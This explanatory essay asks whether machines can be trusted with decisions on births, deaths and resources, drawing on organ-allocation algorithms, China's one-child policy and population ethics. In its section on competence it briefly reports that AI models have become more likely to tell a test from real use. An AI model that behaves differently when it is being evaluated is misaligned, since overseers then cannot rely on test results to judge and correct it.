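# Can a machine be trusted with decisions about births, deaths and resources for a whole population?

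## What it would mean to hand such decisions to a machine

A population-scale decision applies a single rule or system to everyone in a large group, such as all the patients on a national waiting list. Delegating it to a machine means letting a formula, score or AI model determine the outcome, in law or in practice. The gravest such decisions concern how many people are born, who stays alive, and how a society shares or conserves scarce resources.

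The United Kingdom already lets a computer make part of the decision about who receives a donated liver. On 31 March 2026, 570 people were on the country's active waiting list for a liver, according to *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) from NHS Blood and Transplant, the health service body that runs organ donation. Some patients die before they are offered one. When a liver comes from an adult donor who died in hospital after a brain injury, and no child or emergency case has first claim on it, a computer ranks the adults who could receive it. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the hospital treating the first person in the ranking has 45 minutes to answer the offer. If it declines, the offer passes to the next person.

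Governments and armies have handed over parts of such decisions. Chinese planners drew on population projections when they limited most couples to one child. The Indian state of Telangana cancelled ration cards by matching databases, and an international commission uses a formula to set the catch of southern bluefin tuna. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists, the army used a program named Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. No system today manages a population's births, deaths and resources together, so the evidence on whether a machine could be trusted with all three comes from systems that handle one part.

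### Four kinds of machine

The word "machine" covers things that work very differently inside, and the differences affect how far anyone can check them.

People write every step of a fixed formula. NHS Blood and Transplant ranks its "super-urgent" liver patients, whom doctors expect to die within days without a transplant, by blood group and time on the list. Anyone with the list could work out the order by hand. Such a rule may still be bad, but its faults are visible.

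A statistical score takes its weights from past records, but people choose what it predicts and which facts it may use. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes one that Grace Lyden and colleagues built for American heart patients. It combines five laboratory measurements with the use of four therapeutic devices. The researchers fitted it to the records of 21,859 patients and tested it on 8,256 others. Such weights stay fixed until someone changes them, and a committee can change one by hand. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that in May 2023 the British liver scheme set the weight for being in hospital to zero.

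Other systems learn the rule itself from data. A neural network that analyzes tissue slides may contain millions of adjustable numbers, few of which correspond to any medical fact a doctor could name. Its developers can measure how often it is right, but explaining why it gave a certain answer for a particular patient is much harder.

An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending an instruction, and uses the result of each to choose the next. A score, by contrast, is a number that someone else must act on. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. At the top level, the user is an observer who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. Its examples at that level are Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which writes research papers. Neither controls anyone's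 food or medical care. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The two papers probably differ on where full autonomy begins.

### Advising, deciding by default and deciding alone

How much a machine decides is separate from how it works. Officials might use a neural network only for advice, yet carry out the result of a one-line formula without review.

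If a machine only advises, nothing happens until a person chooses. If it decides subject to human objection, its output takes effect unless a person stops it. If it decides alone, nobody has the chance to stop it in an individual case. Specialists make similar distinctions by describing where people stand in relation to a "loop". In *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025), a person who must approve is in the loop, a person with a veto is on the loop, and a person who only watches is near it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds people "over the loop", who set the objectives and review overall results. If they are the only people involved, humans still govern the system, but nobody looks at individual cases.

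Working arrangements mix these degrees. British policy makes the transplant surgeon responsible for deciding whether to accept a liver, but the computer does more than advise, because a hospital can accept an offer only for the named patient. The surgeon can refuse the liver but cannot change the order in which patients are offered it, or give it to someone in the next bed who seems to need it more.

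This matters for laws that require a person to make the final decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that Canada's directive on automated decisions in federal institutions allows less delegation as the stakes rise, and requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics holds that life and death decisions should not be handed to AI systems. The effect of either rule depends on which step counts as the decision, since a human already decides whether to accept an organ, but a computer chooses between patients.

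### What "trusted" would have to mean

Whether such a machine can be trusted depends on five questions: who chose its goal, whether its model of the world is right, who can overrule it, how an affected person can challenge it, and who is accountable when it is wrong. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others.

The goal usually takes the form of an objective function, a quantity the system is built to maximise or minimise. When American planners began to rewrite their kidney allocation rules in 2003, they concentrated at first on maximising the years of life that recipients gained, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, lists three goals that the National Health Service considered for livers: the patient's need, the use gained from the liver, and the benefit of the transplant, meaning the difference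 it makes to survival. These goals can favour different patients, so the choice between them decides who gets the organ.

| Patient | Chance of being alive in five years without the transplant | Chance with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| B | 20% | 85% | 65 points |
| C | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

A rule based on need gives the liver to A, who is most likely to die without it. One based on use gives it to C, who is most likely to survive with it, and one based on benefit gives it to B. The British scheme follows benefit. A working group recommended that goal in November 2014, but it had already been instructed to look for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the date of registration. Much of the choice was therefore made in those instructions, before anyone had built a score.

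A machine's model of the world can be wrong because its target variable, the measurable thing it predicts, differs from what its designers care about. The liver score predicts survival, but in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for quality of life to count as well. A model can also predict badly. The British Liver Trust calls the survival forecast a "best guess", based on what happened to similar patients, that leaves out differences between individuals. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues checked their models by simulating who would have received livers in a group of patients whose records they had not used to build the models. Such a test can show that a model fits only the data it was built from, but not that survival is too narrow a thing to predict.

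Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, check, stop or overrule a system, as when a surgeon reads a donor's medical history and refuses the liver. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. A person who used to make the decisions now has to check the system's. Checking is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, university students doing a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure the bias in medicine, which is to count the cases in which a person gives up a correct first judgement for a wrong answer from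 the system.

The strength of the bias among professionals remains uncertain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found weak evidence of the bias or none. This is somewhat reassuring about surgeons, but the survey also notes that prediction tasks can make the bias worse, and ranking patients by expected survival is a prediction task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that, to be effective, overseers need to know they are allowed to override the machine, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, have information about its confidence and limits when they make a decision, and face no harm to their careers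 for disagreeing with it.

A patient is usually in a weaker position than a surgeon. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York resident who urgently needed a lung, sued over boundaries under which a lung from just across the New Jersey border would have gone to a less sick patient there. The organisation running the system later replaced the fixed boundaries with a radius around each donor hospital. Holman was challenging a rule, while someone whose test result a clerk has mistyped needs a much quicker remedy, but both must first find out how the system reached its result. PSC Support and the other patient groups asked for peer review of the liver calculation and an explanation of it that patients could follow. Publication may not be enough. David Robinson, who spent years studying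 the American kidney rules through documents and interviews, told a Stanford seminar that a few minutes with insiders had changed his perspective.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear the consequences. NHS Blood and Transplant gave an explanation when it reported that an "unexpected and untested change" to the liver scheme in September 2019 had, for eight days, altered the number of patients who appeared by name in the rankings. It is harder to ensure that someone bears the consequences. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) argues that ordinary accountability is strained when people and machines share influence over a decision. Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when nobody seems fairly to blame for a harm because a machine made the choice.

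### Competence and the human alternative

Greater competence helps mainly with the second of these questions, the accuracy of the model. Even perfect forecasts for patients A, B and C would not establish which of them should have the liver. The American kidney planners faced this difficulty when one of their proposals matched organs to recipients largely by expected longevity. The government objected that the proposal broke the law against age discrimination, and more accurate forecasts could not have answered that objection.

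Competence is also hard to establish for the newest systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged", with leading systems succeeding at hard tasks and failing at some simpler ones. It adds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. A simple score, such as a transplant score with a couple of dozen inputs, cannot make that distinction, so in that respect it is easier to trust than a far more capable agent.

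None of this counts against machines until we look at what they would replace. Before 2018, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the local British transplant centre received the first offer of a liver and gave it to its sickest suitable patient. A patient's chances therefore depended partly on which centre had listed them. Rejecting the national ranking because it is imperfect would mean preferring the old system without having examined it.

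The heart study compared a new score with the six urgency categories into which American hospitals now sort heart patients, some of them by exception. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the score reached 0.807 at identifying which waiting patients were in most danger, against 0.693 for the categories. The researchers then re-ran the allocation of 45,530 donor hearts. The patients whom the score put first were closer to death. Of those patients, 15.7 percent died within six weeks if they had no transplant, against 11.2 percent of those whom the existing system put first. William Parker, one of the researchers, said that the change could save even more lives, but this is a projection from old records. It also depends on very sick patients doing well enough after surgery, and the British Liver Trust warns that the sickest liver patients may not.

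Doctors at seven transplant centres will make different mistakes, some of which offset one another, while a national rule repeats the same mistake for everyone it covers. But the rule is easier to fix. When NHS Blood and Transplant removed the faulty change on 19 September 2019, it corrected the rankings for every centre at once.

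## Births: the calculation behind China's one-child policy

China kept its one-child limit for 35 years, including more than twenty when Chinese women were already having too few children to replace the population. By contrast, NHS Blood and Transplant took eight days to remove a fault from the British liver ranking.

The case for the limit rested partly on a computer model. A small group led by Song Jian, a missile scientist, projected China's population a century ahead and concluded that couples should have one child. The model was only advisory, since political leaders made the rule and local officials enforced it. But according to Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Song persuaded China's leaders that his answer was the only way out. Believing this would have left them little to decide.

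### From missiles to births

Song had trained in the Soviet Union and specialised in cybernetics, the study of how to control machine systems. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), which excerpts a review from the journal Science, describes him as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, a scientist whose advice Mao Zedong trusted. Whyte, Wang and Cai write in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) that Song's access to computers and his political connections helped him dominate debates among professional demographers.

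The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced how Song came to the subject. As the British writer Matt Ridley retells her findings, Song first visited the West in 1978, for a congress on automatic control in Helsinki. Over a beer, the Dutch professor Geert Jan Olsder told him about *The Limits to Growth*, a book sponsored by a think tank called the Club of Rome.

*The Limits to Growth*, by Donella Meadows and three colleagues, appeared in 1972 and reported the results of a computer model, World3. The model treats the world as a single unit and tracks its population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources, each of which affects the others. More people and more factories use up resources faster. Industry then has to spend more of its capital on extracting what remains, which leaves less for replacing machinery and supporting farms. When the researchers let existing trends continue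 in the model, industrial output and food per person fell during the twenty-first century, and the population followed as death rates rose. Economists attacked such models for their thin evidence. William Nordhaus called his 1973 critique of World3's forerunner, built by Jay Forrester, "Measurement without Data".

Olsder had already worked on similar problems. In 1974 he and Strijbos published an optimisation study in *World Dynamics*, citing work on Forrester's model. In September 1975 they presented a paper in Nice about steering the population of a single country.

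### A population as something to steer

Control theory deals with systems that someone can adjust. For example, an engineer might look for the schedule of thrust that moves a rocket from one state to another as quickly as possible, within limits such as the fuel on board. *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, by Olsder and Strijbos, applies this approach to a country's population. The starting state is the present number of people at each age, and the target is a smaller population with the same age profile. The planner adjusts the number of births per year to reach that target as quickly as possible.

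With no further conditions, the solution is trivial. The planner immediately cuts births to the level needed to sustain the smaller population, holds them there, and waits one maximum lifespan until everyone born earlier has died. But in the meantime, a few workers might have to support many old people. The calculation therefore includes a condition that people of working age must always make up at least a set share of the population.

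Their first example, which they admit is "not very realistic", shows the effect of the condition. Nobody dies before the maximum age, people count as workers until they reach half of it, and workers must be at least a third of the population. The planner has two full lifespans to reach the new population, which can be no smaller than an eighth of the original. The planner can reach that minimum by halving births for the first half-lifespan, halving them again for the second, and halving them once more after that. A deeper cut at the start would leave workers below a third of the population by the end of the first half-lifespan.

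The authors wrote that they were "not concerned with the social and political problems involved" in managing a population. They described their solution as open-loop control, meaning the planner fixes the whole schedule in advance and does not adjust it as later measurements come in.

### Song's equation

Olsder and Strijbos let the planner choose the number of births directly. In a real country, births depend on how many women there are and how many children each has. According to *Modelling the impact of birth control policies on China's population and age* (Wang, Dessalles and Chou, 2022), Song worked in 1979 with an equation that counts the mothers, and the variable he let the planner control was the total fertility rate. This is the average number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life.

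The equation tracks the number of people at each age. Each year, some people in each age group die and the rest become a year older. If there are 1,000 women aged 30 and two die during the year, there will be 998 women aged 31 the next year. New people enter only at age zero. To find how many girls are born, the modeller multiplies the number of women at each age by the birth rate at that age, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the share of babies who are girls.

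In symbols, p(t, a) is the number of women of age a at time t, and μ(a) is the death rate at that age:

∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂a = −μ(a) p(t, a)

p(t, 0) = η F ∫ b(a) p(t, a) da

The first line covers ageing and death. In the second, F is the total fertility rate, b(a) describes how childbearing is spread over a woman's life, and η is the share of babies who are girls, naturally about 0.48 or 0.49. The planner can change only F. A computer can work out the number of people of every age in any future year from the present population, the death rates and a value for F.

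Suppose that F stays at one. Even if every girl survives to become a mother, a thousand women have 480 daughters, who have 230 daughters, who have 111. Each generation is slightly less than half the size of the one before. The next table rounds this to exactly half and assumes that three generations are alive at any time.

| | Oldest generation | Middle generation | Youngest generation | Total | Share in the middle generation |
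|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 33% |
| One generation later | 200 | 200 | 100 | 500 | 40% |
| Two generations later | 200 | 100 | 50 | 350 | 29% |
| Three generations later | 100 | 50 | 25 | 175 | 29% |

Two generations after the limit begins, there are four grandparents for every grandchild. The last column shows why such a policy can look successful for a long time. If the middle generation does the work, workers' share of the population rises at first, because there are fewer children, and falls only when the large older generations retire. A rule like the Dutch one, that workers must never make up less than a third of the population, would have excluded this path.

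### The choice of target

Planners can use the equation to steer a population towards any size, but somebody has to choose that size, and philosophers have no agreed formula for the right one. Whyte and colleagues report that Song's group claimed China's best population in about 2080 would be 700 million or less. China had nearly a billion people when the group made this claim, so it was recommending a reduction of about 300 million or more.

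According to *Policy Case Study* (White, 2019), a group of leading Chinese scientists announced in 1979 that the population must not exceed 1.2 billion in 2000 if China was to reach its economic goals. Deng Xiaoping's government wanted output of 1,000 dollars per person by that year, a figure it later cut to 800. The scientists concluded that most couples would have to stop at one child.

These targets differ greatly in what they require, because a young population keeps growing for decades after its birth rate falls, as its many children become parents. Demographers call this momentum. Keyfitz (1982) calculated in *Population and Employment in China* that if Chinese fertility had fallen in 1980 to the level at which each generation replaces itself, slightly more than two children per woman, the country would still have had 1.222 billion people in 2000 and more than 1.5 billion by 2075.

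If couples had complied at once, a two-child limit would have brought China's population within two percent of the target for 2000. By 2080, the same limit would have left China with more than twice the 700 million people that Song's group wanted. Anyone who accepted the 2080 target had in effect already rejected a two-child limit, regardless of the computer's later calculations.

Planners could also have controlled the time between births instead of the number. Wang and colleagues modelled a rule that lets women have any number of children but makes them wait between births. Using Chinese birth and death rates from 1981, they found that the population would eventually shrink if the wait was longer than about 39 months. This result describes the distant future and assumes that everyone obeys, so the rule would not have met the target for 2000 by itself. But it does show that the population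 could have been reduced without a one-child limit. Earlier research that Whyte and colleagues cite concluded that a rule of two children with a gap between them could have brought fertility down to about replacement level.

### What the projections left out

The data used in the model were poor. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010), an American radio programme, that Song's mathematics suffered from the "flimsiness of its empirical foundations", since China had no reliable population data at the time. Keyfitz, who visited in January 1982, treated every statement about the country's population and growth as provisional until the census that June. The forecasts he collected of China's population in 2000 ranged from 1.155 billion to 1.329 billion, partly because the forecasters assumed different birth rates, and Song's group was projecting about five times as far ahead.

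Better data would not have solved a deeper problem, which is that the equation treats F as a number the planner sets. In the villages, F depended on the decisions of millions of couples who had strong reasons to want more than one child. White explains that farms needed family labour and that villagers, unlike many city workers, had no pensions. Daughters usually married into other villages and took on obligations to their husbands' families, so parents without a son risked a destitute old age. Liang Zhongtang, a Chinese critic of the plan, argued in key meetings that many rural families would find a limit of one child unthinkable, but according to Marketplace, Song won the argument.

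The government used force to make up the difference. Lowering F in a model does not account for this coercion. Couples needed a permit to have a child, and women had to have regular examinations so that officials could find unapproved pregnancies. In the worst cases, officials put women on trucks and took them away for abortions or sterilisation. Whyte and colleagues report that in 1983 alone, China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, and fitted 17.8 million women with intrauterine contraceptive devices.

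Villagers had little chance to contest the rule openly, so they evaded it. White describes families who hid pregnancies, bribed officials, or came home from a long absence with an "adopted" baby. Some villagers attacked or killed the people who had performed abortions on their relatives. Many local officials shared the villagers' views and found it easier to report false numbers than to enforce the rule against their neighbours.

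Under pressure to have only one child, some families who wanted a son killed newborn girls, and the sex ratio later became badly skewed. This changes η, the share of babies who are girls, which a simple projection holds constant. When fewer girls grow up, the next generation has fewer mothers, and the population falls faster than the planner intended.

An equation that follows every age group does predict ageing. The problem was that Song's group had stated its goal as a total number of people. Keyfitz warned as early as 1982 that one-child families would create a "very awkward age distribution" in about 2040, when the large generation born in the 1960s would claim support in old age.

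### How much the model mattered

Historians disagree about whether Song's projections caused the policy or helped leaders to justify it. Greenhalgh considers them decisive. *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (Greenhalgh, 2003) argues that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, contrary to the common view that they came from a repressive communist regime. The publisher's description of Greenhalgh's *Just One Child*, which draws on twenty years of research, says that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" the making of population policy.

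Whyte and colleagues attribute the policy mainly to politics. Deng and other leaders wanted income per person to grow as fast as possible, and slowing population growth was one way to achieve that. They were already considering a one-child limit in 1978. Chen Muhua, the official in charge of stricter birth control, pressed for it, probably with support from top leaders. On this account, the projections gave the leaders a scientific-sounding reason for a policy they already wanted.

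The dates support Whyte and colleagues' account of the origin of the idea. *Susan Greenhalgh* (Kocsis, 2010), a Hungarian translation of Greenhalgh's 2003 article, reproduces her references, which show that Chen argued for planned population control in the People's Daily in August 1979. Song and two colleagues published their quantitative report on 31 January 1980, and his group's article on the country's population goal appeared in the People's Daily on 7 March. In September, the Communist Party issued its "Open Letter" defending the policy. Song may have shown his results to leaders before he published them, so the order of publication does not show how much he influenced the final choice.

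The two accounts are also closer than they seem. Greenhalgh herself writes that "scientific decision-making" broke a political logjam, which implies that some leaders already wanted a strong policy but could not get it. The evidence fits a limited but important role for the model. Leaders had already chosen to restrict births, and Song's century-long projection made the most extreme policy look necessary when demographers and social scientists were proposing softer ones. Whyte and colleagues add that the record of how the leaders reached their decision is still unclear, which makes it hard to say who should answer for it.

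### What the policy did to the birth rate

China's steepest fall in fertility came before the one-child policy. The total fertility rate fell from close to six in about 1970 to between 2.7 and 2.8 at the end of the decade. By 2015, when Whyte and colleagues wrote, it was perhaps 1.4 or 1.5, so at least 70 percent of the decline had happened by 1980.

Couples may not have freely chosen to have fewer children in the 1970s. A campaign called "later, longer, fewer" demanded late marriage, gaps of at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. Wang and colleagues describe the campaign as encouragement without enforcement, but evidence from Whyte and colleagues suggests otherwise. Local workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles, and officials threatened to deny household registration to babies born outside the quota, which would have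 cut them off from ration coupons and schooling. Birth-control operations rose sharply in several campaign years. Whyte and colleagues conclude that coercion was the main cause of the fall in births, while greater wealth and better access to contraceptives contributed somewhat.

After the one-child policy began, fertility dropped briefly, rose again, and fluctuated for most of the 1980s. One reason for the rise was a revised marriage law in 1980 that made it easier to marry young. The average age at first marriage fell by about two years, which accounted for at least 16 percent of the rise in fertility in 1981. In 1984 the government relaxed the policy in most of the countryside, allowing couples whose first child was a girl to have a second. Fertility began a lasting fall only at the end of the decade. By then the economy was growing quickly and local officials could lose their jobs for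 missing birth targets.

The Chinese government has often claimed that the policy prevented 400 million births, a number that also came from a projection. In the late 1990s, researchers working for the national birth-planning commission drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970, when the rate had fallen slowly from 37.0 to 33.4 per thousand people, and extended it to 1998. They assumed the line showed what would have happened without birth control, and counted the shortfall from it as prevented births. The total for 1970 to 1998 was 338 million. Officials later moved the starting date to 1980 and raised the number to 400 million.

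Whyte and colleagues tested the assumption against 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits, among them Brazil, South Korea and Thailand. The straight line put China's birth rate in 1998 at 28.4 per thousand, but the average in the 16 countries had fallen to 22.0 by then. These countries are an imperfect guide to what China would have done, but they are better evidence than a line drawn through two decades that included a famine. China's economy also grew faster than theirs, which would probably have lowered its birth rate further. Whyte and colleagues don't offer a replacement for the 400 million figure. They attribute most of the decline after 1980 to economic development, and point out that China's neighbours in East Asia reached very low fertility without comparable coercion.

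### Thirty-five years to change course

Fertility fell below replacement level in the early 1990s, much sooner than many policymakers had expected. *Pronatalist Pivot* (Atkinson, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) explains why the government did not respond. The 2000 census gave a total fertility rate of 1.22, but most Chinese experts dismissed it because they thought parents and officials were still hiding births and the true figure was near 1.8.

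When the count of births turned out low, experts attributed it to concealment. Their suspicion was reasonable, since local officials had manipulated birth figures in the 1990 census and people had learned to hide births after years of being punished for them. Enforcement had therefore damaged the only data that could have shown the policy's error. The 2010 census finally persuaded the government and its advisers that fertility might be well below 1.8.

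Even then they moved slowly, because many policymakers feared that births would rebound if they lifted the limit. In 2014 the government allowed a second child to couples in which one partner was an only child. It announced a general two-child limit in December 2015, but fertility kept falling. In 2021 it raised the limit to three and abolished the penalties for unauthorised births. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an unwieldy bureaucracy and a reluctance to admit past mistakes contributed to the delay. Career incentives also discouraged change. Officials who missed their birth targets could be denied promotion, while Song rose to the Communist Party's Central Committee and became president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

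The government now wants more babies. Business Today's *China records 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025* gives the official number of births for each recent year.

| Year | Births in China (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 10.62 |
| 2022 | 9.56 |
| 2023 | 9.02 |
| 2024 | 9.54 |
| 2025 | 7.92 |

China had 17 percent fewer births in 2025 than in 2024. The rate of 5.63 per thousand people was the lowest since the communists took power in 1949, according to AP's *China's population falls again as births drop to lowest rate since 1949* (2026). Experts put the total fertility rate at about one. The planners of 1980 tried to impose that rate, and China has reached it four years after it stopped punishing people for having more children. Part of the fall may be temporary, because 2025 was a year of the snake, which many Chinese parents consider unlucky. But people over 60 already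 make up 23 percent of the population, and the number of people of working age is shrinking.

Since 2025 the state has paid parents 3,600 yuan (about 500 dollars) a year for each child under three. Xinhua's *China distributes childcare subsidies to over 25 million babies in 2026* (2026) reports that the payment had reached 25.16 million children by July 2026 and that the programme would cost about 110 billion yuan over the year. Twenty-eight provincial-level regions have moved to make hospital births free. The government has also begun to tax condoms and has stopped charging matchmakers and day-care centres a tax.

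It is too early to judge the national subsidy by the birth figures. The government introduced it in July 2025, after almost all of that year's babies had been conceived. Local schemes have run for longer, but their results are hard to interpret. The city of Tianmen offered parents of a third child benefits worth up to 165,000 yuan and reported 17 percent more births in 2024, though births also rose nationwide that year.

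Atkinson and colleagues doubt that cash alone will achieve much. Based on surveys, they think many Chinese couples have fewer children than they would like, and families most often blame the cost and pressure of raising a child. The latest measures address part of that complaint. In September 2026 Lei Haichao, head of the National Health Commission, promised affordable childcare close to parents' homes or workplaces, according to Xinhua's *China to create more friendly environment for childbearing with better childcare services* (2026). The government's current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, aims only to keep the number of births from falling further.

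## Why there is no agreed formula for how many people should live

A machine in charge of births would have to choose a target population, as Song Jian's group did for China. To do that, it would need a rule for ranking populations of different sizes, which would settle, for example, whether many good lives are better than fewer excellent ones. Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that looks for such a rule. It became a significant field only after the British philosopher Derek Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984, and its specialists still have not agreed on a rule.

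### Three simple rules

In the formal arguments, welfare is a number that measures how good a life is for the person who lives it. Zero means the life is neither good nor bad for that person, and a negative number means it is not worth living. Suppose a planner could bring about one of three populations, and that everyone within each population is equally well off.

| Population | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Average welfare | Total above a critical level of 10 |
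|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion | 80 | 700 billion |
| B | 20 billion | 50 | 1,000 billion | 50 | 800 billion |
| Z | 2,000 billion | 1 | 2,000 billion | 1 | −18,000 billion |

The total view adds up everyone's welfare and ranks Z first. The average view ranks A first. A critical-level view ranks B first. It subtracts a set level, here 10, from each person's welfare before adding up the results, so any life below that level counts as a loss.

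Choosing Z is an instance of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The total view implies that, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, repeat Parfit's description of such lives, which might contain nothing better than potatoes and Muzak.

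The average view avoids this result but has a worse fault. Starting from A, suppose the planner can add either 10 billion people at welfare 70 or half a billion people at minus 10. The 10 billion would have very good lives but would lower the average from 80 to 75. The half a billion would have lives not worth living but would lower the average only to about 75.7, because there are fewer of them. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the people who suffer, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

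Critical-level views lead to it as well. With the level at 10, adding 10 billion people at welfare 5 counts as a loss of 50 billion, although all of them have lives worth living. Adding the half-billion people at minus 10 counts as a loss of only 10 billion.

More elaborate formulas have not done better. In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng described one that stays close to the total view for small populations and approaches the average view for large ones, but it too leads to the sadistic conclusion. Formulas that weight people by their rank within the population avoid the repugnant conclusion, but under them it is sometimes better to take from the worst off and give to the best off.

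Arrhenius and colleagues explain why we can't treat extra births as neither good nor bad and judge a policy only by its effect on everyone else. Suppose one policy adds a billion people whose lives are barely worth living, and an otherwise identical policy adds a billion people with excellent lives. If both additions are neutral, the two outcomes are equally good. But the outcome with the excellent lives is surely better, so the additions cannot both be neutral.

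### Arrhenius's theorem

Theorems proved by the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius make it unlikely that a new formula would avoid all such failures. *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) shows that any welfare-based ranking of populations that satisfies three reasonable conditions leads to at least one of three counter-intuitive conclusions, two of which are the repugnant and sadistic conclusions.

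Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives a simpler theorem from a book by Arrhenius that was then unpublished. It has four conditions:

- Quality: at least one population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone who already exists better off, while adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make things worse.
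- Inequality aversion: for any group of well-off people, there is some larger number of worse-off people such that it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, at a chosen level between the two.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

No ranking can satisfy all four. To see why, suppose that A is one of the excellent populations that the quality condition describes.

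| Population | Compared with the line above | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 80 | | |
| 10 billion at 81 and 1,990 billion at 1 | At least as good | Dominance addition |
| 2,000 billion at 2 | At least as good | Inequality aversion |
| 2,000 billion at 3 | Better | Egalitarian dominance |
| 10 billion at 80 | At least as good | Quality |

The last line describes the same population as the first, so A would have to be better than itself. If 1,990 billion extra people are too few to satisfy inequality aversion, the same argument works with a larger number.

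Anyone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can avoid the impossibility result by giving up the quality condition. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore replaces that condition with one that is harder to reject. The new condition rules out the "very repugnant conclusion", in which the larger population also contains people who suffer terribly. The total view leads to this conclusion too, because population A has a total of 800 billion, while a billion people at minus 100 and 1,000 billion people at 1 together have 900 billion.

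The 2011 theorem has five conditions. Its proof is also a cycle, which starts from a population with many excellent lives and some terrible ones.

1. This population is at least as good as one in which the terrible lives become barely worth living but a much larger number of the excellent lives sink to the same level. The condition here is that a slight gain for one person cannot outweigh a huge loss for enough others.
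2. That population is at least as good as a vast one in which every life is barely worth living. This uses the condition that replaces quality: adding enough excellent lives can be at least as good as adding some terrible lives along with any number that are barely worth living.
3. The vast population is better than another of the same size in which everyone is slightly worse off. This is egalitarian dominance.
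4. The slightly worse population is at least as good as one that contains all the original excellent lives and a great many at the lowest positive level. The condition is that a slight loss for one well-off person can be worth accepting if it raises enough worse-off people almost to that person's level.
5. This last population is at least as good as the one at the start, because adding people with positive welfare, however many, is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives.

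The theorem holds even if we could measure everyone's welfare exactly, so better information about people would not help. It assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. But Arrhenius says he can restate the problem without this assumption, in terms of what someone ought to choose. That version leads to a situation in which every available action is forbidden.

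A more promising objection challenges the proof's assumption that a finite number of slight changes, such as shortening a life by a minute, can connect any two levels of welfare. Arrhenius defends this assumption in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*. If some gap in welfare were too wide for slight changes to cross, a ranking could place excellent lives above any number of mediocre ones and still satisfy all the conditions. A few philosophers think this is possible.

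The theorem shows that at least one widely held belief is false, but it does not show which one, or whether there is a right answer. Moberger argues in *Impossible Ethics* that such results do not support moral scepticism. Simon Knutsson rejects the common view that population ethics has no satisfactory theory. He points out that people disagree about whether one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering, and that some insist a satisfactory theory must allow it. But denying it also has a drawback, because the simplest formula that counts only suffering would rank an empty world above a happy one containing a single person in pain.

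### People who exist because of the policy

Parfit's non-identity problem shows why a planner making decisions about births cannot avoid ranking whole populations by asking whom a policy harms. Wang and colleagues, for example, modelled a rule for China that makes women wait more than three years between births. A woman who waits will conceive from a different egg and sperm, so a different child will be born. Suppose the government rejects the rule, the population grows, and a girl is born into a poorer and more crowded country. If her life is worth living, she can hardly complain that the decision harmed her, because under the rule she would never have existed.

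Policies unrelated to birth control can also change who is born, by changing when people meet or have children. Arrhenius and colleagues note that most of the people climate policy will affect are not yet alive, and that most of them will be born only if governments choose a particular policy.

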